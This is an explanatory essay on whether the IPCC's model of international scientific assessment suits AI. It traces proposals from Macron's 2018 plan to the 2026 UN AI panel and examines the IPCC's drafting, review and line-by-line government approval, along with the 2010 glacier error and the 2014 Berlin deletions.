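# The IPCC model for international scientific assessment of AI and its limits

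## What is a scientific assessment, and why do people want an IPCC for AI?

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers. The experts read and weigh what other scientists have published and say how far a government can rely on it, but they run no experiments themselves. The best-known body that does this work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since 2018, politicians, scientists and technology executives have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence so often that "an IPCC for AI" is now a stock phrase.

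A scientific assessment takes more work than the word "summary" suggests. For one recent IPCC assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on some 14,000 papers, according to Ho, Barnhart and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Ministers won't read that many papers, and few could judge which of two conflicting papers to believe.

### Where assessment stops

Radiation is probably the clearest example. Since 1955, a United Nations scientific committee (UNSCEAR) has evaluated the sources and effects of ionizing radiation. It doesn't set or enforce standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency and other bodies base safety rules on its findings. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), credits this separation with preserving trust in the committee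 through decades of geopolitical tension. The drawback is that UNSCEAR depends on others to act, and its narrow mandate excludes matters such as economic impact.

Some public bodies already do research on AI, and others regulate it. The UK, the US and Japan set up government AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024, and their staff do research by testing AI models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) notes that these institutes had no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does regulate. An assessment body would review the institutes' results alongside everyone else's and tell governments what the combined evidence shows, without doing its own research or regulating.

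Scientific assessment is harder to separate from advice. An adviser recommends a course of action, while the IPCC aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". Its reports may describe what an option would probably achieve, but they do not recommend that a government choose it. This distinction is real but less sharp than it sounds, because somebody has to decide which problems and remedies the experts will examine, and leaving out a remedy can influence a decision about as much as recommending against it.

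### The technology and the three bodies

Most of the proposals concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions, rather than one job such as reading X-rays. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the declaration they signed at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments used "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when more capable ones are released.

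Three bodies matter for the comparison:

- The IPCC dates from 1988 and has 195 governments as its members, while scientists write its reports. Government delegates then approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line.
- The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report from here on) came out of the Bletchley summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, each nominated an adviser, but the independent experts who wrote the 2026 edition had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
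- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. It presents an annual report to the Global Dialogue, a UN meeting of governments on AI governance.

The AI Safety Report follows the IPCC's rule about policy advice. Its 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, 2026).

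### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Accuracy alone does not make such a body good, since many correct reports go unread. The standard scholarly account of what else matters is *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). The team studied water management, crop research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and asked why decision makers used some scientific information and ignored the rest. The paper builds its answer up from a simplified example.

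Information is *salient* when it is relevant to the choices its user faces. Scientists may work on questions that fascinate other scientists but have no bearing on a decision maker's choices. Salience also depends on timing. A farmer, for example, needs to know before planting when the rain will come.

If a second scientist contradicts the first, the decision maker has to believe one of them and will go with whoever seems more plausible. This is a question of *credibility*, meaning whether the information appears to meet standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Most users cannot check whether it does, so they judge by who took part, how the process ran, and whether the organisation has been right before.

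A second decision maker, from another country with different interests, will also want to know who chose the questions, who took part, and whether anybody considered the concerns of people like them. *Legitimacy* is the perception that the process was unbiased and fair to everyone with a stake in it.

Each audience judges all three for itself, so a document that readers in Washington accept may be rejected in Harare. Cash and colleagues also argue that each has a threshold, and that an assessment that falls below any one of them can fail however well it does on the other two. Their example of failure on salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s, which addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity treaty and was largely ignored by them. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy, as participants from developing countries began to object that the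 process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

These three qualities can conflict. Involving politicians in choosing the questions increases salience, but it can make the science look politically influenced. Credibility may recover if politicians are excluded, at the risk of a report on questions nobody asked. The team's later journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise all three together. This is sound advice, but it leaves open how much of one to give up for another, which is roughly what the designers of an AI body disagree about.

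### The proposals, 2018 to 2024

The idea of an IPCC for AI came from France and Canada. President Emmanuel Macron proposed it in March 2018 when he released France's AI strategy, according to *AI & Global Governance* (Miailhe, 2018), an early essay in favour of the idea. In June, he and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada issued a joint statement. In November, Macron promised the UN's Internet Governance Forum "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence" (*IGF 2018 Speech*, Macron, 2018). He wanted it to have a large scope, covering ethical, technical and scientific questions, with support from the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency.

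Macron mostly hoped to borrow the IPCC's standing as a global point of reference. Under the mandate that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published that December, the new International Panel on AI would produce reports and assessments at its members' request. But its mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", which assumes that adoption is the goal. The IPCC has no comparable mission to promote anything. Miailhe wanted to copy the IPCC's way of building an international consensus around a base of facts. He acknowledged its flaws, which critics said included imprecision in how it attributed certainty and the value judgements involved. He also thought an AI panel would need to scrutinize "grey literature", reports that no scientific journal has reviewed, more closely than the IPCC did, because so much writing on AI is of that kind and its quality varies widely.

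The panel never appeared in that form. The US opposed it, fearing that rigid standards would slow AI development, and the planners renamed it the Global Partnership on AI, as WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported in January 2020. Malik Ghallab, who co-organised a preparatory forum in Paris, had already said in CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that the partnership was inspired by the IPCC but would work differently. It launched in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the US, which had dropped its opposition because it was wary of China's influence on the technology. The partnership's experts were to conduct research and pilot projects, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. The IPCC does neither, and it has 195 members. Bengio, who also figures in the later story,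 co-chaired the partnership's working group on responsible AI.

Interest returned in 2023, after chatbots had brought AI to the attention of heads of government. In July, Ho and colleagues, who included Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described a "Commission on Frontier AI". It would convene experts to assess the technology's opportunities and risks and, like the IPCC, aim to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They suggested that it could also adopt the IPCC's line-by-line approval if legitimacy were the main concern. They took the idea of a founding "Conceptual Framework" from the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, to provide a shared vocabulary for a field whose researchers often misunderstand each other.

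Ho and colleagues thought the objective worthwhile but were not confident that an IPCC for AI would work. IPCC authors can draw on a mature discipline when a government objects to a finding. Ho and colleagues observed that AI risk had comparatively little research behind it, so experts nominated by states would lack that protection against political interests. They concluded that a commission with broad political representation might be unable to build scientific consensus effectively, and that lighter panels with less political authority might suit the pace of change better.

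Three months later, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt (2023) made the best-known case for the idea in a Financial Times article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, and Schmidt, who had run Google, wrote that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI was, how fast it was developing and where the main risks lay. They admired the IPCC's restraint in doing no research of its own and, as they described it, making no policy proposals, which they thought kept it free of conflicts of interest. Within days, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

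The proposal copied only part of the IPCC's design. Governments make up the IPCC's membership and approve its summaries, but the AI panel would be run by computer scientists and researchers "rather than political appointees or diplomats". The signatories also gave the panel work that goes beyond assessing what others have found. It would estimate timelines for technological milestones and help to produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they would be comfortable sharing detailed information. This protection responds to a real problem, because a panel with no power to demand data has to persuade people to hand it over, though a reader may discount the idea a little because several signatories led AI companies or had done so.

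By 2024 the debate had shifted to who should participate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, concluded that no single body could be inclusive, fast and rigorous at once, and that several should divide the work. The UN would produce periodic scientific reports with deep involvement from member states, as the IPCC does, because that involvement gives the findings political legitimacy.

A month later, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. Its first recommendation was to create an international scientific panel, with the IPCC and UNSCEAR as precedents. The panel would start with 30 to 50 members, who would serve in a personal capacity and reach their findings independently. The advisory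 body borrowed from the IPCC the idea of a public, impartial source of information for all countries, and of a link to a political forum like the one between the IPCC and the annual UN climate conference. It proposed its own timetable, with an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and ad hoc reports when new risks emerged.

The UN AI panel grew out of that recommendation, and both critics and supporters have called it an IPCC for AI, according to AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*. But proponents of the idea wanted different things from the IPCC model. Macron wanted its prestige, Suleyman and Schmidt wanted its distance from policy, and the UN's advisers wanted its universality. Most of these proposals omitted line-by-line approval by governments, the IPCC's most distinctive feature, or made it optional.

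### Four difficulties

Any of these designs has to cope with features of AI that climate science has to a much smaller degree or not at all.

One difficulty with applying the IPCC model to AI is speed. The IPCC works in cycles of several years, while Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A finding that was correct when written can be irrelevant by the time a minister reads it, which is a failure of salience. Velasco and colleagues accept that AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels have provided.

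Climate scientists mostly work from measurements that other scientists can examine, whereas much of the best evidence about a new AI model is held by the company that trained it. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that this creates a dilemma, because scientific rigour favours peer-reviewed research, but a panel that uses only peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information.

Experts also disagree on major questions, including whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and more evidence has not yet settled the disagreement. The 2026 AI Safety Report still described the technology's overall trajectory as "deeply uncertain", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Such disagreement damages an assessment's credibility because anyone who dislikes its implications can point to the dissenters.

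Finally, some of the findings are dangerous to publish. Climate scientists can show all their working because a sea-level projection can't be used as a weapon. But AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals in 2023, as Ho and colleagues noted, and an assessor who explains exactly how a model did so could help some readers do the same. If the assessor leaves out the details, everyone else has to take the finding on trust. Companies use this argument too. The UN's advisory body observed that they often cite safety as a reason for not disclosing system specifications, and it is hard for outsiders to distinguish that reason from ordinary commercial secrecy.

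## How does the IPCC produce a report, and where does its authority come from?

Each proposal for an IPCC for AI borrowed some part of the IPCC. In the IPCC's full procedure, governments and scientists take turns working on a report over several years, and detailed written rules set out who may change what at each stage.

The IPCC is a small organisation that relies on many volunteers. When the InterAcademy Council, a body representing the world's science academies, reviewed it in *Climate change assessments* (2010), the permanent Secretariat in Geneva had ten staff, while more than a thousand unpaid scientists carried out the assessments. Member governments meet in plenary about once a year to make the major decisions, and they elect a Bureau of roughly 30 scientific leaders to oversee the work. Three Working Groups cover the physical science (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (Working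 Group II), and ways to limit emissions (Working Group III). Each produces one volume per cycle, and a shorter Synthesis Report then combines the three.

The sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. The seventh is under way. Governments agreed on the outlines of its three main volumes in Hangzhou in February 2025, and the IPCC (2025) plans to release the Synthesis Report by late 2029.

### One volume, from outline to final draft

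The Working Group I volume of the Sixth Assessment Report, finished in August 2021, is a good example because the IPCC has published the drafts and the comments on them. The dates below come from the IPCC's page on the volume, its author page and the volume's *Preface*.

| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Drafting of the outline at a "scoping meeting" in Addis Ababa | Invited scientists, officials and other experts |
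| September 2017 | Agreement on the outline | Governments in plenary |
| September to October 2017 | Nomination of authors | Governments, observer organisations, Bureau members |
| January 2018 | Selection of authors | Bureau |
| April to June 2019 | Review of the first draft | Experts |
| March to June 2020 | Review of the second draft | Experts and governments |
| 31 January 2021 | Cut-off for new literature | |
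| May to June 2021 | Written comments on the final draft of the summary | Governments |
| 26 July to 6 August 2021 | Approval of the summary, acceptance of the report | Governments, with authors present |

The whole thing took four years and three months, of which the pandemic accounts for about four months.

Governments agree on a report's outline before anyone writes a chapter. The outline consists of chapter titles and indicative bullet points, which leaves authors a lot of freedom in how they treat a topic but less in which topics they cover. The InterAcademy Council's committee complained that fixing the outline so early makes it hard to bring in new science. In this example, the outline was nearly four years old when the volume came out.

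Governments have less control over who writes the reports. They and the observer organisations (UN agencies, non-governmental groups and others) nominate candidates, but the Bureau of the Working Group makes the selection and may add experts known from their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of regions, a balance of men and women, and some newcomers to the IPCC. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, a team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. For the seventh cycle, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 experts from 3,771 nominees. About 51 per cent of them come from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 44 per cent in the sixth cycle. Experts from industry are also eligible, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet.

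Nomination still gives governments some influence over the result. Scientists from developing countries told the InterAcademy Council that the officials who handle nominations in their capitals sometimes passed over the best candidates because they didn't know them or because politics counted for more than qualifications.

Of the 234 experts usually credited with the 2021 volume, 31 were Coordinating Lead Authors, who took charge of major sections, and 167 were Lead Authors, who wrote with them. The other 36 were Review Editors, whose job is to check that the authors deal properly with criticism, not to draft text. A further 615 Contributing Authors supplied information when the teams asked for it.

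Lead Authors work from published research, giving priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes if they check the quality of each one themselves. They may not use blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications as sources, and generally may not use newspapers. If a source isn't publicly available, they must provide a copy, which any reviewer can ask to see. A company that wanted to keep its test results secret would therefore have trouble getting them into an IPCC report. Authors must also record views that they consider scientifically valid but cannot reconcile with the consensus, and they use fixed terms to express the confidence and probability of their findings.

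The IPCC's count of 14,000 papers for this volume may be a little high, since the *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6* found 13,487 different references in the volume's chapters.

Any interested expert can then register to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments comment together on the second, which comes with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. The authors must reply in writing to every comment on both drafts, and the IPCC (2024) publishes the comments and replies alongside the finished report. For this volume it received 23,462 comments on the first draft and 51,387 on the second, an average of about 380 replies for each of the 198 authors. Governments sent another 3,158 comments on the final draft of the summary.

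Those comments came from 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments. About three quarters of the IPCC's members therefore sent no written comments on the text, though all members were entitled to negotiate it.

### Approval and acceptance

At the end of the process governments endorse the report, but they endorse different parts of it in different ways.

*Approval* applies to the Summary for Policymakers. It means that government delegates have discussed the text in detail, line by line, and agreed on it in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. *Acceptance* applies to the chapters underneath. It means that governments have not gone through the text line by line but regard it as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. The distinction appears on the cover of each volume, where the IPCC's rules require the words "but not approved in detail". The Lead Authors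 remain responsible for what the chapters say. One reason for the lighter treatment is practical, since no plenary could negotiate thousands of technical pages. (The longer text of the Synthesis Report gets an intermediate treatment called *adoption*, in which governments work through it section by section.)

*Governmental Approval*, by the social scientist Kari De Pryck, describes how a sentence gets through an approval session. If delegates object to a sentence, the report's authors respond and may suggest another wording. If a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair can send them to a "huddle" at the back of the room. A larger dispute goes to a "contact group", a formal side meeting with two delegates as chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any compromise returns to the plenary, where silence counts as agreement. When no compromise is possible, governments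 may delete the sentence or record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes. In 2021, the first session held online took more than 186 hours of meetings.

Once a Working Group has approved its summary, the full plenary can't alter it, because every government was free to attend the Working Group's session. The plenary can note substantial disagreements and must then formally accept the report, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

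After governments have approved the summary, the authors may have to change the chapters to match it. A critic can fairly say that this gives the negotiation some influence over the chapters. But apart from grammar and minor editing, authors may make only the changes that consistency requires, and they must list those changes in writing. The summary is also supposed to be consistent with the chapters in the first place.

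### What the authors can refuse

The IPCC's written rules on approval give authors no formal veto at the approval session. Under the procedures, Coordinating Lead Authors "should be consulted" so that the summary is fully consistent with the main report. This is a weaker role than in the common description, which Live Science gave in an explainer, that authors can veto any text they consider inaccurate.

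In practice, the authors have something close to a veto. De Pryck, who observed plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, concludes that governments generally cannot change a statement without the authors' consent, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Both sides know that the summary is useful only if scientists stand behind it. In one dispute, authors got a paragraph reinstated by threatening to resign. Authors also come under strong pressure to compromise, and De Pryck notes that they do not always want to.

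This power works much better against additions than against deletions. If a government proposes a sentence that the research does not support, the authors can object and the sentence will probably be rejected. They have no comparable objection when governments agree to remove a sentence that the research does support, since a shorter summary can still be accurate in every line. A reader can therefore put a good deal of trust in what a Summary for Policymakers contains, but has to look in the chapters to find what it leaves out.

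### Where the authority comes from

The IPCC can't force anyone to believe its findings, and it has no power over national policy. Its authority seems to come from several things that have built up together.

One source of the IPCC's authority is its UN origin and broad membership. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988, and any country that belongs to the UN or the meteorological organisation counts as a member. This gives it an advantage that the Global Partnership on AI never had, because a government that distrusts Washington or Brussels doesn't have to see the IPCC as a body that belongs to other countries.

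The governments' agreement to the text matters at least as much. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that the world's governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". This has a practical use in negotiations. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, observe that countries usually don't call the agreed view into question in the UN climate talks, which also run on consensus. (One of the four worked in an IPCC support unit, so this is partly an insider's judgement, but De Pryck also counts approval among the main reasons for the IPCC's legitimacy with policymakers.)

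"Ownership" overstates governments' commitment to the reports they approve, though. Approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science afterwards, but does not always prevent it. After governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, the United States stated on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all of the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision by the climate conference to "welcome" the report.

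IPCC reports have a ready audience of decision-makers under the UN climate treaty, the Framework Convention on Climate Change, whereas most scientific reports have to find an audience after publication. The treaty's scientific advisory body discusses the reports, and the treaty's annual conference can formally ask the IPCC for a technical paper on a particular question. The IPCC also tries to keep its review periods from clashing with the treaty's meetings, since many of the same officials have to deal with both.

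Anyone who doubts a finding can also trace it to its sources, or consult a scientist who can, though few sceptics will trace it all the way. Statements in the summary carry references in curly brackets to the chapter sections that support them, and those sections cite the underlying papers. For the 2021 volume, Working Group I began to document and preserve the data behind the figures so that others could find and reuse them.

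Finally, the IPCC has produced six assessments. Cash and colleagues found that users go partly by a body's track record, which a new body lacks. The IPCC has also had three decades to refine its procedures, and has built up a pool of people who know how to use them. Even so, newcomers made up 63 per cent of the 2021 volume's authors.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributes to the IPCC's authority, because there has been only one IPCC. We can't compare it with a version that lacked government approval or a treaty.

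### The glacier error and the 2010 review

A single paragraph can also damage a long record. In 2007, the Working Group II volume of the Fourth Assessment Report said that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others and that the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" was "very high". The Independent quoted the passage when the mistake became news. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said that the claim was "not based on an iota of scientific evidence". The error mattered because hundreds of millions of people live downstream of those glaciers.

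In a statement on 20 January 2010, the IPCC's leaders conceded that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not properly applied the required standards of evidence (IPCC, 2010). They defended the Synthesis Report's broader conclusion that glacier loss would accelerate and reduce water supplies. They said the mistake was in a regional chapter of a 938-page volume and in a box in the Technical Summary. Governments accept both of these parts without discussing each line, but delegates might not have caught the mistake even if they had. Expert reviewers had a chance to catch it, and the InterAcademy Council's committee found that the authors had not adequately considered some of the reviewers' comments.

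The IPCC made things worse by responding more than a month after the error had become widely known, and by not saying outright that there had been an error or whether it would be corrected. Its leaders blamed a vacant communications post and poor contact with the 2007 report's teams, which had since disbanded. The episode also came soon after private emails between climate scientists were leaked, and polls in the United States and Britain showed that public confidence in climate science had fallen.

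In March 2010, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review of the IPCC. The Council appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, and they took evidence from more than 400 people in about four months. They examined procedures and did not reassess the climate science. They concluded that the process had been "successful overall", but that the IPCC's management had barely changed since 1988 while its task had grown enormously.

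Part of the problem was the kind of evidence available. The committee cited an analysis of the Third Assessment Report in which peer-reviewed articles made up 84 per cent of Working Group I's references, but only 59 per cent of Working Group II's and 36 per cent of Working Group III's. Much useful information on local impacts or on industry is never published in journals, so the committee rejected calls to ban sources that aren't peer-reviewed. It thought the existing rules for checking them were adequate but that authors often hadn't followed them. Miailhe's worry about grey literature in AI concerned the same weakness.

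The committee wanted the IPCC to:

- set up an executive committee to take decisions between plenaries, with some members from outside climate science
- limit the chair to one assessment cycle, because twelve years was too long
- publish criteria for choosing authors
- strengthen the Review Editors and tighten the rules on unreviewed sources
- adopt a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy

The last of these filled a gap, because in 2010 the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest or disclosure policy for its chair, its other leaders or its authors. Critics had questioned Pachauri's service as an adviser to energy companies and on their boards. The committee did not investigate that complaint, but it described what a good policy should look like. It defined a conflict of interest as an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation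 an unfair advantage. An institution should avoid such conflicts unless it has no alternative. A strong opinion alone is not a conflict of interest, and an institution can handle strong opinions by putting people who disagree on the same team. The committee suggested confidential disclosure forms covering employment, consulting, shares, patents and research funding, and a senior official to judge them. It also wanted checks on whether authors or Review Editors would be reviewing their own work or their employer's. It wanted the rules to cover leaders, authors, Review Editors and technical staff.

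The IPCC acted on much of this within two years. Its governments adopted a protocol for handling errors in May 2011 and revised the IPCC's procedures at Kampala that November (IPCC, 2011). By June 2012, according to the published minutes of that month's plenary, the IPCC also had a conflict-of-interest policy and rules for electing the Bureau. It now has a list of unacceptable sources, in line with the committee's request for clearer limits, and the Bureau must report to the plenary on how it chose the authors.

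Under the error protocol, anyone can report a suspected mistake to the Secretariat. The leaders of the relevant Working Group decide whether to pursue it and consult the original authors. If the authors deny the error, outside experts can be brought in, and the IPCC publishes any correction on its website. The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Nobody can use it to add new findings, so a chapter that was right when its authors finished it stays unchanged, however much the science has changed since.

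Other advice from the committee had less effect. It wanted unreviewed sources to be labelled as unreviewed, but the revised rules put all sources into the reference list without that label. It also thought that authors were overwhelmed by review comments, since the Fourth Assessment had received about 90,000. It suggested that they reply in full only to the most important comments and not reply to editorial ones. The IPCC still promises a written response to every comment on the first two drafts, and the Sixth Assessment received 206,478 comments in all.

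## What does line-by-line approval by governments gain and cost?

IPCC authors disagree about line-by-line approval. The negotiation gives a summary its political weight, but it can also remove the paragraphs that some authors most wanted ministers to read. The IPCC's record is now long enough to check both claims.

### Inside an approval session

In late October 2014, about 450 people met in Copenhagen to finish the Synthesis Report of the Fifth Assessment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, studied ethnographically how delegates and authors agreed on that report's summary. She concluded that their consensus is really on the document as a whole, not on individual statements. They reach it once both sides can find enough of their own view in the document, and it rests on compromises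 from earlier stages. A delegate may accept one sentence because he has won another elsewhere, so a single line doesn't necessarily state what each of the 195 governments believes.

Some of the bargaining happens before the approval session. The authors learn from governments' written comments on the draft which sentences will cause trouble. According to De Pryck's later work, they then ask whether they can defend each of those sentences from the literature, and whether any government would refuse to accept it. Sometimes they keep the sentence and prepare to argue for it, and sometimes they remove it themselves. This self-censorship is probably the hardest drawback of approval to measure, because the minutes don't record it.

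In the approval session, delegates object to sentences as unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced or too prescriptive, often sincerely. De Pryck found that most comments make the summary clearer, and that delegates sometimes provide a useful reality check on abstract claims. A small group of countries dominates the discussion.

Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, used governments' written comments on draft summaries to test whether national interests explain which governments object to which passages. Governments were more likely to try to shape the text when they had something at stake, and they concentrated on passages with consequences for their own economies. The pattern holds for oil producers, countries that eat a lot of beef, and countries that are highly vulnerable to climate change. Bayer and Crippa take no view on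 motives. An island state that asks for more on sea-level rise may be right to do so, even though it is pursuing its own interests.

Approval usually makes a summary longer. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reported that Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final texts and found that the summaries had grown by 17 to 53 per cent. Passages on observed temperature increases grew by 67 per cent, and text on the "hiatus", an apparent slowdown in surface warming after 1998, grew by 137 per cent. One of Mach's co-authors, Chris Field, had co-chaired an IPCC Working Group and has defended approval in print, but a word count is hard to bias. It also doesn't show whether the added text contains findings or caveats. Politically sensitive passages shrank when governments could not agree on them, and the best-known examples come from a session in Berlin.

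### What governments cut in Berlin

In April 2014, six months before the Copenhagen meeting, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of Working Group III's volume on limiting emissions. They argued hardest over two subjects.

One was a breakdown of greenhouse gas emissions by country income group, using the World Bank's categories. It showed rapid growth in the emissions of upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil. The 1992 climate treaty instead lists the industrialised countries of the time in an annex and expects them to act first, and China isn't on that list. In 2014 governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the future of that division was one of their main disputes. Any government that wanted to replace the old list could have used an IPCC-approved graph of emissions by income as an argument.

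Governments removed the income-group figures and the accompanying text. Bayer and Crippa cite this removal as a case of successful government influence. They think governments very likely feared that the figures would set a precedent for obligations to cut emissions or pay money.

The other subject was international cooperation, including the performance of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emission targets for industrialised countries. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, took part in the contact group that negotiated this passage. Soon afterwards he published a letter of complaint, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), in which he wrote that delegates had deleted almost three quarters of the text. Only one sentence remained on Kyoto's performance, to the effect that the protocol offers lessons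 on matters such as participation and environmental effectiveness.

The deleted material survived in the underlying report. The volume's Technical Summary has graphs of total and per-person emissions by income group, and shows that in 2010 the median high-income country emitted nearly ten times as much per person as the median low-income one. Stavins' chapter still concludes that Kyoto achieved less than it could have, because some industrialised countries stayed out or did not comply and others received credit for reductions that would have happened anyway.

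Stavins suggested that "Summary by Policymakers" would be a more accurate title than "Summary for Policymakers." He thought the delegates were doing what their governments had sent them to do. But many of them also negotiated in the UN climate talks, and he saw a conflict of interest when they edited text about those talks. He also complained that one or two countries could get a sentence removed, because a single objection could stop the whole approval.

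In July 2014, *Science* published three short articles by people who had worked on the volume. In one of them, *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of the figures. De Pryck notes that they were among the researchers who wanted to make the chapters and technical summaries more visible, where governments are less likely to have toned down the language.

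Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha disagreed that politics had simply overridden science. In *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, they argued that governments had a real reason to contest how authors group countries, because the grouping has political consequences even when the numbers are accurate. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the Working Group, and his colleague Jan Minx made a similar argument in *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values*. They compared scientists to mapmakers who chart possible routes, and policymakers to navigators who choose among them. In their view, facts and values are too entangled for either group to work alone.

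Censorship seems the wrong word for the deletion, since the same graphs remained free to download in the same volume. Dubash and his colleagues are also right that no grouping is neutral. Sorting countries by their emissions since 1850 would have drawn objections from a different set of governments. But this is a better argument for adding a second graph than for having none. Ministers who read only the summary could see how fast the world's emissions were growing, but not which groups of countries accounted for the growth, a question close to the centre of their negotiations.

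### Does consensus make the IPCC understate risk?

Some critics think that consensus also makes the IPCC too cautious about the climate itself. The best-known version of this argument is *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues. They argued that scientists lean towards less alarming estimates because their profession values restraint, scepticism and dispassion. Their examples included Arctic ozone depletion and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

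Several comparisons with observations supported them:

- Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave (2012) found that sea level had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, against an IPCC best estimate of 2 millimetres.
- Julienne Stroeve and colleagues (2007) calculated that September sea ice in the Arctic had shrunk by 7.8 per cent per decade between 1953 and 2006. The climate models behind the Fourth Assessment gave an average of 2.5 per cent.

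The Fourth Assessment also projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of this century. This range excluded future rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, which the IPCC considered too poorly understood to quantify. The summary included this caveat, but anyone who missed it would have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

Other comparisons go against the argument. In 1990 the IPCC projected that, if emissions continued unchecked, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade and the sea would rise by about 6 centimetres per decade. Warming since then has been closer to 0.2°C per decade, and the sea has risen at little more than half the projected rate, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the scenario assumed. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with observations,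 rising to 14 after a correction for the difference between assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) similarly checked the sea-level projection in the Second Assessment. It had put the most likely rise over 30 years at almost 8 centimetres, and the actual rise was about 9. The projection came this close partly by luck, because it underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres and overestimated other sources. The Himalayan glacier error of 2007 clearly exaggerated the danger rather than erring on the side of least drama.

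On this evidence, the IPCC seems to have been about right on temperature and too cautious about ice, which its authors understood less well. That is narrower than a general bias towards understatement. It is also weak evidence against government approval, since Brysse and colleagues were mostly describing the habits of scientists, and the IPCC's authors, rather than governments, left ice flow out of the 2007 range.

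Governments have approved some dramatic sentences. The 2021 summary calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. It also warns, with low confidence, that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out if emissions are very high. Governments could have insisted on dropping the sea-level warning as too speculative.

Approval probably does more to soften statements about responsibility than to soften alarming findings. De Pryck cites research suggesting that the summaries are worded to avoid implicating particular actors or sectors, and that governments are unlikely to accept statements that could compromise their positions in the climate talks. The Berlin deletions fit this explanation much better than a general fear of alarming people.

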